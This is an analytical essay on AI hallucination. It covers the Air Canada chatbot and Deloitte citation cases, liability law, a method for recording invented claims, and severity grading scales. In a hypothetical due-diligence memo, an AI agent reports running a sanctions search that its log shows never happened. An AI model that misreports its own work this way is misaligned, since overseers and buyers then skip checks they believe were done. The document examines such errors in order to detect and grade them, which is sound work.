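On 11 November 2022, the day of a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for the refund within a week and spent months corresponding with the airline, which admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not pay. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to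 pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. (The tribunal seems to have added up the two fares wrongly, which left the damages C$10 short.)

The correct policy was on Air Canada's website, but nobody established whether the chatbot had access to it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and an employee could have written the chatbot's answer. Without the system or its logs, we can't run the recurrence test, so we can't tell from the decision whether a model's limitation played any part.

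The deployment failure is much clearer. Whatever produced the refund advice, it had the airline's full authority, and an airline can foresee that grieving customers will act on such advice. Someone could have compared the chatbot's answer with the policy page. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site, but did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

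### References that nobody looked up

The Deloitte case is better documented. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that do not exist, including a book on the welfare agency Centrelink attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. According to correspondence from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the report also quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's order that had no such paragraphs.

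In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said that just before delivery its staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, they had entered the complete list of sources. If this account is right, the necessary information was available to the tools. But asking a model to "complete" a citation means asking it to fill gaps, and models are known to invent references.

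Deloitte's investigation attributed the citation errors to the tools, so a model limitation is very likely. It isn't certain, because nobody has published a rerun and the letter doesn't rule out mistakes in the draft that the staff entered.

The error was foreseeable, because Deloitte had trained the team on the technology's limits and on reviewing all outputs against source materials. Its accounts of the review differ. In the September letter, it wrote that staff had reviewed the output and caught some but not all of the errors. In October, Deloitte's chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Either way, searching a library catalogue would have shown that the book was invented.

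The client also had a chance to notice the errors. Three days before the report's date, department staff sent Deloitte a list of broken footnote links under the heading of formatting issues. Checking links could not have caught the Centrelink book, because its citation had no link. A welfare academic noticed the errors after publication and alerted a journalist.

The report also had more authority than its references deserved, because readers of a formal assurance review expect someone to have checked the sources it cites. The department had approved AI only for analysing computer code. In a September 2025 letter, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s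 unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), officials told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded that sum, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract.

Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and maintained that its findings were unaffected. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page lists another round of corrections in February 2026.

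A year later, the firm had a similar problem. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Western Australia wants its money back for an A$166,000 study of university mergers that also contained invented references. This time Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used generative AI to gather research, summarise and proofread. Disclosure reduces the false authority of a text, but someone still has to look up the sources. The study also gave a total of A$399 million for costs that added up to A$659 million, though AI may not have caused that error.

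### The dispute over who should verify

Developers can argue that once a limitation is widely known, the duty to verify passes to the user. The maker of a general-purpose model can't foresee every task, while the user knows the stakes and often has the source. The Deloitte case fits this argument well because the staff knew the tools made errors, had the sources and could have looked up each reference in minutes. Some companies that sell AI services also leave customers to bear the losses the AI causes. JPMorgan does this with its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

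Critics answer that this treats a foreseeable defect as an excuse, when a manufacturer who knows how a product fails has more reason to fix it. In a debate covered in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Green member of the European Parliament said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Warnings also help only people who can act on them. A patient can't compare a diagnosis with a photograph that disappeared inside the software, and Moffatt had no reason to distrust the airline's own website.

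The developers' best reply is that the charger is a poor comparison, because a charger that never explodes still charges phones, while a model that never invents anything would have to decline many questions it could have answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, for example, removed correct answers along with wrong ones. If developers had to pay for every false statement, they might withdraw their models from medicine and law, where some users have no affordable alternative.

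However, critics don't have to demand perfection. The same check removed many of the wrong answers, so at least some of the errors that reach users reflect a choice about cost and convenience. Other precautions sacrifice almost nothing. For example, a model that asks for a missing X-ray withholds no useful answer. On this view, the defect is the failure to take a reasonable precaution, which a single false sentence doesn't prove.

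This position seems stronger, but it doesn't make developers solely responsible. Responsibility should depend on who can prevent the error. The developer can train a model to ask for missing input and publish how often it fails to do so. The organisation that deploys the model controls what goes into it and who checks the result, and a professional can compare the result with the source. All three have a greater duty when the limitation is known.

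Chaturvedi and colleagues similarly conclude that organisations must govern hallucination rather than wait for it to disappear. They base this on the inevitability results, but the conclusion holds without them, because even a temporary defect needs a check while it lasts. When several parties share responsibility for checking, each may rely on the others to do it. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that deployments routinely lack a named person or organisation accountable for them, so somebody has to assign each check to a named party.

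### How the law divides the duty

Legal liability generally depends on what a party did, promised or sold, and only slightly on whether an error was inherent in the technology. Moffatt's claim of negligent misrepresentation required a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss, none of which depends on how a chatbot works. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it leaves open whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline, because Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on.

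Professionals and contractors have duties of their own. Courts sanction lawyers who file invented citations, whichever tool produced them. The Australian department based its demand on the contract, arguing that the final payment depended on a report of professional quality.

Under product liability, by contrast, the injured person does not have to prove negligence. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that EU consumers can claim compensation for damage from defective products under rules dating from 1985. Directive 2024/2853, which covers software, updated these rules in 2024. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, a deadline ActuIA confirmed in October. It applies to products placed on the market after that deadline.

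According to ActuIA, the new directive makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. If a tool invents a diagnosis and a patient is injured as a result, the patient may have a claim against the company whose name is on the tool, even if another company built the model. A traveller in Moffatt's position would still have to rely on negligence, contract or consumer law.

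Even an injured patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. According to the directive's preamble, information is not itself a product, so courts may also have to decide whether a hallucinated sentence is a defect in the software or merely wrong information.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. In October 2026, Parliament was divided over whether to bring such rules back. For now, a person who loses money through invented advice must rely mainly on national law.

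### Why accuracy is not enough

Regulators also try to prevent hallucinations before anyone is harmed, usually by requiring accuracy. Li and colleagues find this emphasis throughout EU law, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. They describe US law as a more flexible mix of consumer protection, competition and sector-specific rules that lacks coherent safeguards against hallucination. They support making models more accurate, but warn of an "accuracy paradox", in which people use a system less critically the more reliable it seems, which weakens the checks on its remaining errors.

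Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but its users check less carefully and catch only 30% of errors instead of 90%. The share of answers with an uncaught error then rises from 1% to 1.4%. If users still caught half of the errors, the share would stay at 1%. So the paradox is possible, but a fivefold drop in the error rate leads to more uncaught errors only if users' checking gets much worse. Li and colleagues may also overstate the contrast with existing regulation, since by their own account Sweden's data protection authority includes human review among its accuracy measures.

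The missing-image study by Asadi and colleagues is a stronger reason not to regulate by accuracy alone. The researchers gave four leading models six standard tests of visual understanding with the images removed. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, because they could often infer the answers from patterns in the questions. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray test, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average without seeing any X-rays.

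A regulator that required only a high score on that test would have approved a system that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues recommend removing each type of input during testing and measuring how much the answers change. A hospital could do the same before buying an image tool by submitting a few requests without an image and checking whether the tool prompts for one.

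## Recording what was invented and how much

After assigning responsibility for an invented output, an investigator still needs to describe what it contained. The description should come before any grade of severity, because only the grade depends on how people will use the text. The same overstated sales figure may do no harm in brainstorming notes but cost a bank millions in a loan file.

A made-up example shows what the description needs. A pump manufacturer is thinking of buying parts from a supplier called Orvane Castings. It has an AI agent write a due-diligence memo, which is a background check on the supplier's management, finances and legal history. The agent recommends a contract worth £6 million a year. Most of the memo is accurate, but a reviewer finds five invented items:

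- The managing director appears as Helen R. Marsh. The companies register has Helen T. Marsh.
- The memo cites a 2022 High Court judgment that cleared Orvane of supplying defective parts. No such judgment exists.
- Orvane's annual revenue appears as £420 million. The accounts show £42 million.
- The memo quotes Orvane's latest annual report: "No customer accounts for more than a tenth of our sales." The annual report is real, but that sentence isn't in it.
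- Under legal checks, the memo has the line "no sanctions match found". The agent's log shows that it never ran a search.

The word "hallucination" fits all five, but it doesn't help the buyer decide which ones to worry about.

### What kind of thing the model invented

The kind of invention determines where a reviewer has to look and what a reader is likely to do with the claim.

| Invented item | Where to check it | How it changes the risk |
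|---|---|---|
| Source | Library catalogue or court database | Readers take a citation as a sign that evidence exists |
| Quotation | The exact words of the document | The document is real, so finding it proves nothing |
| Person or event | Registers, news archives, recordings | It may attach conduct to a real person or company |
| Number | The original figure and its unit | People feed it into further calculations |
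| Reversed negation | The sentence in the source | One small word turns the meaning into its opposite |
| Cause | Evidence for the link itself | Both facts may be true, so checking each one misses the error |
| Claim to have done something | Logs of what the system did | Readers skip a step they think is finished |

People often don't check whether a cited source exists, even though anyone can look it up. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reviewed a system's answers to scholarly questions and rarely caught false citation details. One expert happened to notice an error because it was in the expert's own name.

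A claim to have done something needs different evidence from the other claims. If the reviewer now searches the sanctions lists and doesn't find Orvane, the line in the memo is still invented, because it describes a search that never happened. A fact-checker who tested only whether Orvane was under sanctions would have passed the line.

Some items belong to two kinds. The judgment is both an invented source and an invented event. The reviewer should record both, because someone who only deletes the citation will leave behind the claim that a court cleared Orvane.

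It also helps to record, as *Beyond Precision* (2026) does, whether the evidence contradicts an item or is missing. The accounts contradict the revenue figure, so the reviewer can correct it at once. The annual report doesn't give the share of sales that goes to Orvane's largest customer, so somebody will have to ask for it.

### A list for medicine

Specialists can adapt the list of kinds to their own field. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, did this as part of a red-teaming study, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system fail. They divide medical hallucinations into seven categories:

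1. False or outdated medical facts
2. Incorrect, misrepresented or fabricated citations
3. Faulty medical reasoning
4. Neglect, distortion or fabrication of the context the user provided
5. Harmful or unsafe recommendations
6. Failure to follow instructions
7. Other inaccuracies, such as confusing gender with biological sex

The researchers built a separate AI checker for each category. A coordinating model always calls the fact and safety checkers, and calls the others when an answer requires them. On 260 test cases, about half of them hallucinations, the system gave the right verdict 81.9% of the time.

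Pan and colleagues then used it on 15 models' answers to 131 medical prompts. False or outdated facts were the most common problem, at 29% for proprietary models and 49% for open ones. Across all categories, the averages were 62.6% and 72.5%. The paper's headline figure of 74% is higher than both, without explanation. The researchers chose prompts that had already made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate, and the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so none of these are everyday rates.

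The list is useful because each category needs a different check, but it mixes what the model invented with how much harm the invention could do. An invented dose, for example, is a false fact and may also be an unsafe recommendation. The sixth category also covers answers with nothing invented, such as an accurate summary that exceeds the word limit. A reviewer who adopts the list should allow several labels per item and record "unsafe" only in the severity grade.

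### Splitting a text into claims

To record how much of a text is invented, a reviewer needs something to count. The usual method comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which tested early chatbots on biographies of 183 people. A language model broke each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements that each convey one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the result. Other annotators looked for each fact in the English Wikipedia and labelled it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of a text is then a simple fraction:

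FActScore = supported facts / all facts

Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 facts in 7.9 sentences, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

The score depends on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether a fact has support, the reference source doesn't contradict itself, and every fact matters equally. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia partly because the first two assumptions hold fairly well there. The third is false for most professional documents. In the Orvane memo, the score would give the director's middle initial the same weight as the company's revenue.

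Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each fact is true. Later checkers searched the web, often separately for each claim. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a model to check answers with fewer searches. It lists the claims in an answer, groups those about the same person, company or event, and rates its confidence in each. If its confidence is high for a whole group, it judges the claims directly. Otherwise it searches, summarises the evidence and uses that summary to judge every claim in the group. The best version needed about three searches per answer, compared with 16 to 107 for the older systems, and was more accurate overall.

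Even so, it accepted 42% of the unsupported claims in one test and 36% in another, while a pipeline based on FActScore accepted 57% and 47%. If the five items in the Orvane memo were typical of those tests, the newer checker would miss about two of them. Automatic checking is therefore a good way to find errors to record, but a reviewer should still check the important claims it passes.

### How the split changes the count

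The same text can get very different scores depending on how the checker divides it into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, not a food critic. If the checker splits the sentence into "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Charles Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", both claims are false and the score is 0%. If it makes one claim about his nationality and one about each occupation, two of the four are true and the score is 50%.

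The researchers also ran six splitting methods on the same collection of computer-written biographies. The average number of claims that followed from the text ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography, and the FActScores also varied. Finer splitting doesn't always raise the score, since the method that found the most claims gave a lower FActScore than most of the others.

Dates and conditions make errors particularly hard to count. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example of a passage stating that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people, excluding its overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, VeriScore, an earlier system, scores the passage at 50%, because it keeps the year and the exclusion attached to the population figure and so finds two claims. RefChecker splits the passage into four claims and scores it at 75%. TriQua also scores it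 at 75%, but it keeps the population figure together with its qualifiers while it looks for evidence, then marks each part separately.

These choices make a larger difference in longer texts. From the same 200 answers, RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims, VeriScore extracted 10,686, and TriQua extracted 10,032, or 15,216 counting each of its qualifiers separately. If those answers contained 500 errors, the error rate would be 9.6% by the smallest count and 3.3% by the largest.

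A checker can also split text too finely. *CREDENCE* (2026) warns that FActScore-style splitting often weakens the words that show how certain a claim is or who made it. "Orvane reportedly owes tax" can become "Orvane owes tax", which the original did not assert.

It is not clear that splitting a single short claim helps. *CREDENCE* reports that splitting improved accuracy on five sets of test claims, by up to 25.8 percentage points on scientific ones. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger found that large models given the evidence did better overall when they judged short claims whole. The results may differ because *CREDENCE* used a much smaller model as the checker. A weak checker gains from simpler questions, but a strong one may lose more from mistakes in the splitting.

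Padding can also raise the score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements could easily score over 80%. Padding also raises the scores of ordinary answers, though by less. When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, removed claims irrelevant to the question, the measured accuracy of long answers fell by 4 to 15 percentage points. Changing either the evidence source or the AI judge moved the scores more than any of the five training methods tested.

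Counting whole answers that contain any hallucination avoids the problem of splitting answers into claims, but it penalises long answers because they have more chances to contain one. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models that answer questions about images. The wordier Gemini models looked worse than the GPT models when the team counted answers, but counting claims suggested that they were not substantially more prone to fabrication.

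A reviewer has to choose a unit for counting claims, but can apply it consistently. A sensible rule is to count each statement that someone could check separately as one claim, including its date, conditions and degree of certainty. The record should give both the number of invented claims and their share of all claims, because padding an output with accurate statements lowers the share without changing the number. It should also list the evidence source and the checker.

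### Specificity, centrality and dependence

The share of invented claims treats them all alike, so the record needs three more fields.

Specificity is how much a claim narrows down the possibilities. A buyer can put "£420 million" straight into a credit calculation but can do little with "Orvane is a sizeable company". A precise figure also suggests that someone looked it up, though it is easier to check than a vague claim. Jiang and colleagues measure the information in a claim c as −log P(c | H), where H is a set of facts that are obvious for the topic, such as "this person exists". With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely given those facts scores 0.01, while a particular birthday, at 1 in 365, scores 5.9. A human reviewer can instead ask whether the claim would be true of most companies.

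Centrality is how much the conclusion depends on the claim. Existing scores handle it poorly. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) built a test of 6,733 questions with answers slightly altered to omit or falsify key information. They found that standard measures tended to be insensitive to these changes. A reviewer can test centrality by crossing out the claim and asking whether the recommendation would still stand.

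Dependence concerns the later statements that build on an invented one. In an answer from *An Expert Schema*, the system expanded the aerodynamics term "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", then gave an explanation that fit the wrong term and might have convinced a non-expert. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) maps such chains for AI research agents by drawing an arrow from each invented claim to any later error that relies on it. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the early stage of the work. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) similarly traces false claims when one agent's output becomes another's input.

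Reviewers should record which errors follow from an earlier one, because correcting the first doesn't correct the rest. The Orvane memo gives the company's revenue as £420 million and also contains the sentence "The contract would equal less than 2% of Orvane's revenue". With the true revenue, the figure is about 14%, so the sentence will stay wrong if someone corrects only the £420 million.

### The completed record

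| Item | Kind | What the check found | Specificity | Centrality | Later statements that rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong middle initial | Person (one detail) | The register contradicts it | High | Low | None |
| Non-existent judgment | Source and event | Court records contain no such case | High | Medium | "Orvane has a clean record on quality" |
| Revenue overstated tenfold | Number | The accounts contradict it | High | High | "The contract would equal less than 2% of Orvane's revenue" |
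| Invented quotation | Quotation | The annual report is real but lacks the sentence | High | Medium | "Orvane could survive the loss of any one customer" |
| "No sanctions match found" | Claim to have done something | The log contains no search | Low | High | "Nothing prevents us from paying Orvane" |

The sanctions line has low specificity because it would be true of most companies, which also makes a reader unlikely to question it.

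If the memo contains 50 claims and each invented item counts as one, the invented share is 5 out of 50, or 10%. If the reviewer splits the judgment into four claims, covering its existence, court, year and outcome, the share is 8 out of 53, or 15%. If the reviewer keeps the original split but also counts the four statements that rely on invented items, the share is 9 out of 50, or 18%. Reiter notes that the number of hallucinations in a text can depend on how one analyses it. All three figures are defensible if the reviewer states the counting rule, but none of them reflects that the sanctions line matters more than the initial.

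The entries can also change as people use the memo. Nothing in it relies on the middle initial yet, but that would change if someone ran the sanctions search with the wrong name.

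## Grading severity by consequence

The record of the Orvane memo lists what the agent invented, but a buyer who has to sign tomorrow also needs to know which items could do the most damage. Researchers have built two kinds of severity scale. One grades the text by how elaborate or confident the invention is, or how far it strays from the facts, while the other grades what would happen if somebody believed it. The two can rank the same errors in opposite orders, and for professional work the consequences matter more.

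### Grading the text

Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced a text-based scale with three levels. They gave 15 models two kinds of prompt, tweets from the *New York Times* and false claims collected by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Crowd workers then labeled the resulting 75,000 passages sentence by sentence. A mild hallucination has only a superficial impact. A moderate one introduces fictitious or off-topic facts. An alarming one adds information that departs radically from the prompt's topic.

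Only the definition of "mild" mentions impact, and the annotation guidelines don't mention it at all. They define the three degrees by whether a sentence contains minimal, partial or complete "delusional information", which is closer to a measure of extent than of severity.

Given the false headline "Kamala Harris and Elon Musk are getting married", a model described a ceremony in California with 50 guests, at which Harris's ex-husband played the saxophone. Rawte and colleagues grade this as alarming, along with a sentence saying that the Eiffel Tower opened on the centenary of the "European Civil War" rather than the French Revolution. They grade a passage announcing that everyone's mobile number would become public that month as only moderate. Yet of the three, readers would be most likely to act on the claim about mobile numbers, perhaps by paying for a bogus opt-out service. The paper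 also classes numerical errors in general as mild, which would put Orvane's tenfold revenue error near the bottom of the scale.

Three graduate students labelled a tenth of the data to test how far people agreed. Their agreement on degree, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), was 0.73 for the news prompts and 0.55 for the false claims. Both figures were lower than those for the other labels. The paper's explanation is that people differ in how they estimate the percentage of a sentence that is hallucinated.

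Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, grade confidence and specificity instead. They generated 600 images that each lacked a key detail, such as a name badge with illegible text or a clock with no readable time, and asked three vision models to supply the detail. Any specific answer had to be an invention. Their scale has five levels:

1. The model refuses to give the detail.
2. It describes the scene but doesn't attempt the detail.
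3. It makes a hedged or partial guess.
4. It confidently states one specific invention.
5. It produces an elaborate or structured invention.

The first two levels contain no hallucination, so only three levels grade severity. The researchers worded each request in five ways, from a neutral question to an order that forbade refusal. Average severity rose sharply from the first wording to the second, then dipped at the third wording for two of the models and at the fifth for the other. The initial rise is hard to interpret because the first wording asked only for a yes or no, which leaves little room for an elaborate invention.

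The scale suits a study of how models respond to pressure, but a professional can learn little from it about harm. Confidently misreading the time on a watch and confidently misreading the dose in a syringe both score 4. If the model hedges that the dose "appears to be about 10 ml", the score drops to 3, though a hurried nurse might still give 10 ml.

### Grading the consequences

In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis et al., 2022), five GPs listened to 57 mock consultations and corrected five notes on each, four written by a computer and one by the consulting doctor. The GPs listed every incorrect statement and every omission. They marked an error as critical if the information had essential clinical importance, specifically if the error would lead to medico-legal liability. The computer's notes averaged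 3.9 incorrect statements, compared with 1.3 in the doctors' notes.

One of the doctors' notes shows how little text a critical error needs. The patient had been vomiting, and the doctor added "mainly bilous", although the patient had not mentioned bile. The note also said that the patient's wife and children had been vomiting, when only one child had. The study lists the first error as critical and the second as non-critical. Bile in vomit can point to a blocked bowel, so that one adjective could change the patient's care, while the longer sentence about the family probably wouldn't. (The senior clinician on the study thought the doctor might have used the word out of habit.)

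Liability is a practical test of severity because doctors have a fair idea of what could get them sued. But it is only a proxy for harm, since an error can hurt a patient without making anyone liable.

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) adapted the idea to tourism. They studied short hotel descriptions that a language model had written from longer ones. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers graded a sample of 60 marked passages by how the company's clients would react.

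| Business impact | Expected reaction | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | None, because the passage contains no actual error | 32 |
| Low | Clients are unlikely to complain | 13 |
| Medium | Clients might complain but would not ask for compensation | 13 |
| High | Clients would probably ask for compensation, or the company's reputation would be at serious risk | 2 |

More than half of the supposed errors were not errors, so it helps to confirm that an output is invented before grading its severity. Of the 28 real errors, only two had a high impact. Statements that contradicted the hotel's own description most often had the more serious effects, followed by those that the description neither supported nor ruled out.

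However, business impact measures only harm to the business. A wheelchair user who arrives at a hotel to find that an AI invented its step-free access may go elsewhere and never complain, so the business impact would count as low. *AI Harmonics* (2025) defines severity more broadly, as the magnitude of a failure's negative impact on any individual, group, organisation, society or environment. A professional grade should use something like this definition, because the people who suffer from an invented claim are often outside the organisation that produced it.

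Translators use a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, explain that a reviewer gives each error a type and a severity level, and that a multiplier for each level converts the list of errors into a score. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used three levels when they applied MQM to machine translations of news. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A minor error wouldn't mislead anyone but makes the text less polished, and reviewers use "neutral" to record a preference. A missing comma is usually a minor error, but it is major in "Let's eat, grandma" because removing the comma changes the meaning.

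Many versions of MQM have a further level, "critical", for errors that do disproportionate harm in a particular application. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because they were testing translation in general and thought the line between major and critical would be too subjective. That is reasonable for comparing translation systems, but their grades therefore account for the reader's misunderstanding and not for its consequences. For example, a missing "not" is a major error in both a film review and a drug leaflet.

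In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used the World Health Organization's harm classes to grade harmful medical advice as causing no harm, mild, moderate or severe harm, or death. Mild harm involves at most a minimal or short-term loss of function and minimal treatment. Moderate harm needs more treatment, prolongs a hospital stay or causes long-term damage. These definitions depend on what happens to the patient and how long it lasts, not on how the advice reads.

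### Where the two families disagree

Suppose a patient's record says "no penicillin allergy" and an otherwise accurate AI summary drops the "no". A doctor who relies on the summary will choose a different antibiotic, perhaps a less effective one. Now suppose the patient is allergic and the summary adds a "no". This error also changes only one word, but the patient may receive penicillin and die.

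| Invention | Rawte and colleagues' degree | Hong and colleagues' level | If a reader believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wedding of Harris and Musk | Alarming | 5 | Embarrassment, for most readers |
| "No penicillin allergy" becomes "penicillin allergy" | Mild | 4 | A less suitable antibiotic |
| "Penicillin allergy" becomes "no penicillin allergy" | Mild | 4 | A severe reaction, possibly fatal |

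"Alarming" is the published grade for the wedding, and the other grades are based on the published definitions. The scale can't separate the two reversals. A reversed allergy is arguably completely false and so deserves a higher degree than mild, but the same argument would raise the other reversal equally.

The wedding story is harmless in some settings, but a news agency that published it would have to retract it and might face a claim for damages.

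Müller and colleagues complain that the standard categories, including Rawte and colleagues' scale, ignore the reader. They point out that a hedged invention that the user notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the user acts on. The criticism is fair, but the example combines whether the reader will believe the claim with what will happen if they do. Severity concerns only what happens. Confidence and detail mainly affect belief, so they are better evidence of whether an invention will escape notice than of how severe it is.

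Text-based grading does have a practical advantage, because a developer comparing models on thousands of answers doesn't know who will read them. For medicine, *Beyond Accuracy: Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Hallucinated Medical Advice* (2026) offers a compromise, a score that searches answers for risky phrases and weights each by the harm it might do. An explicit change of dose counts for more than the mention of a drug, and telling someone not to seek care counts for more than general words of urgency. This is quick and at least reflects consequences, but a correct change of dose scores as high as an invented one. The paper presents the score as a way to compare models, not as a hallucination detector or a threshold for deployment.

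### Why weighted totals can mislead

Severity levels can be turned into a total score by multiplying the number of errors at each level by a penalty and adding the results, but which translation scores better can depend on the multipliers. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to MQM, gives defaults of 0, 1, 5 and 25 for its four levels. An earlier MQM standard, which Freitag and colleagues summarise, recommends 0, 1, 10 and 100. Suppose translation A has 40 minor errors and translation B has one error at the top level. A minor error counts as 1 point in both sets, so A scores 40 penalty points either way. B scores 25 with the first set and 100 with the second, so it is the better translation only under the first.

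Neither set of weights measures how much worse one kind of harm is than another. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24, which was also chosen to keep the rankings stable. That is a sensible reason if the goal is to rank systems, but it is not evidence that a patient should accept 24 mild harms to avoid one severe harm.

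Reporting the number of errors at each severity level is safer when someone is deciding whether to use a system. Reiter notes that a system with more hallucinations overall may be preferable if fewer of them are damaging. A buyer can't see this from the total alone.

### When a model assigns the grades

Grading by hand is slow, so some researchers use a language model. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) studied speech-recognition systems, which turn recordings into text and sometimes add words nobody spoke. Human annotators checked the output of seven systems on 3,611 recordings from company earnings calls and marked the invented words. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then graded each invention as minor (low impact), moderate (partly obstructing the message or shifting its context) or severe (contradicting or altering the meaning). It graded every case five times, and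 the researchers kept the majority verdict. The table shows six of the seven systems.

| System | Recordings with a hallucination | Severe share of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | Over 25% |
| Whisper large v3 | 23.8% | Over 25% |
| Parakeet | 33.7% | Over 25% |
| Canary-Flash | 30.4% | Over 38% |
| Canary | 33.6% | Over 38% |
| Whisper large v2 | 43.8% | Over 38% |

The systems' hallucinations differed in severity as well as frequency. Parakeet and Canary hallucinated on almost the same share of recordings, but more of Canary's inventions were severe. Every system produced fewer moderate inventions than either harmless filler or serious distortions. The researchers chose recordings on which the systems disagreed, so the rates in the first column are much higher than a user should expect from ordinary speech.

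These levels are based on meaning, which only partly determines the consequences of an invented output. "Yes" was one of the most common invented words. It does no harm after a greeting, but it could mislead investors if it follows an analyst's question about whether the company still expects to meet its profit forecast.

The five runs agreed well, with a Fleiss's kappa above 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This shows that the grades are reliable, meaning that repeating the process gives much the same result. The cases graded as severe may still not be severe, because all five runs could make the same mistake, so agreement alone doesn't show that the grades are valid.

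Taking a majority vote helps only if the runs make different mistakes. Suppose a judge chooses between two grades and is wrong 20% of the time. The majority of five such judges would be wrong only about 6% of the time if they erred independently, but still 20% of the time if they all made the same mistakes. Five runs of one model share the same training and instructions, so they may well share their mistakes. A high kappa could therefore mean either that mistakes are rare or that the runs have them in common.

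The study gives reason for caution about the severity grades. Barański and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini as a detector of hallucinations in Whisper large v3's output, giving it the correct transcripts for comparison. Judged against the human labels, only 30% of the passages it flagged were hallucinations, and it missed 37% of the real ones. Detecting a hallucination is a different task from grading its severity, so these results don't prove the grades wrong. But the human annotators' high agreement (a kappa of 0.87) can't validate the grades either, because it measured agreement on which outputs were hallucinations, not on how severe they were.

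Schmidtová and colleagues had similar trouble with model judges. GPT-4o marked far too many errors in the hotel texts, often for nonsensical reasons, and o3-mini marked far too few. Hong and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to grade severity, and they ran it at the setting that makes its answers vary least. Consistency between repeated runs would therefore be even weaker evidence there.

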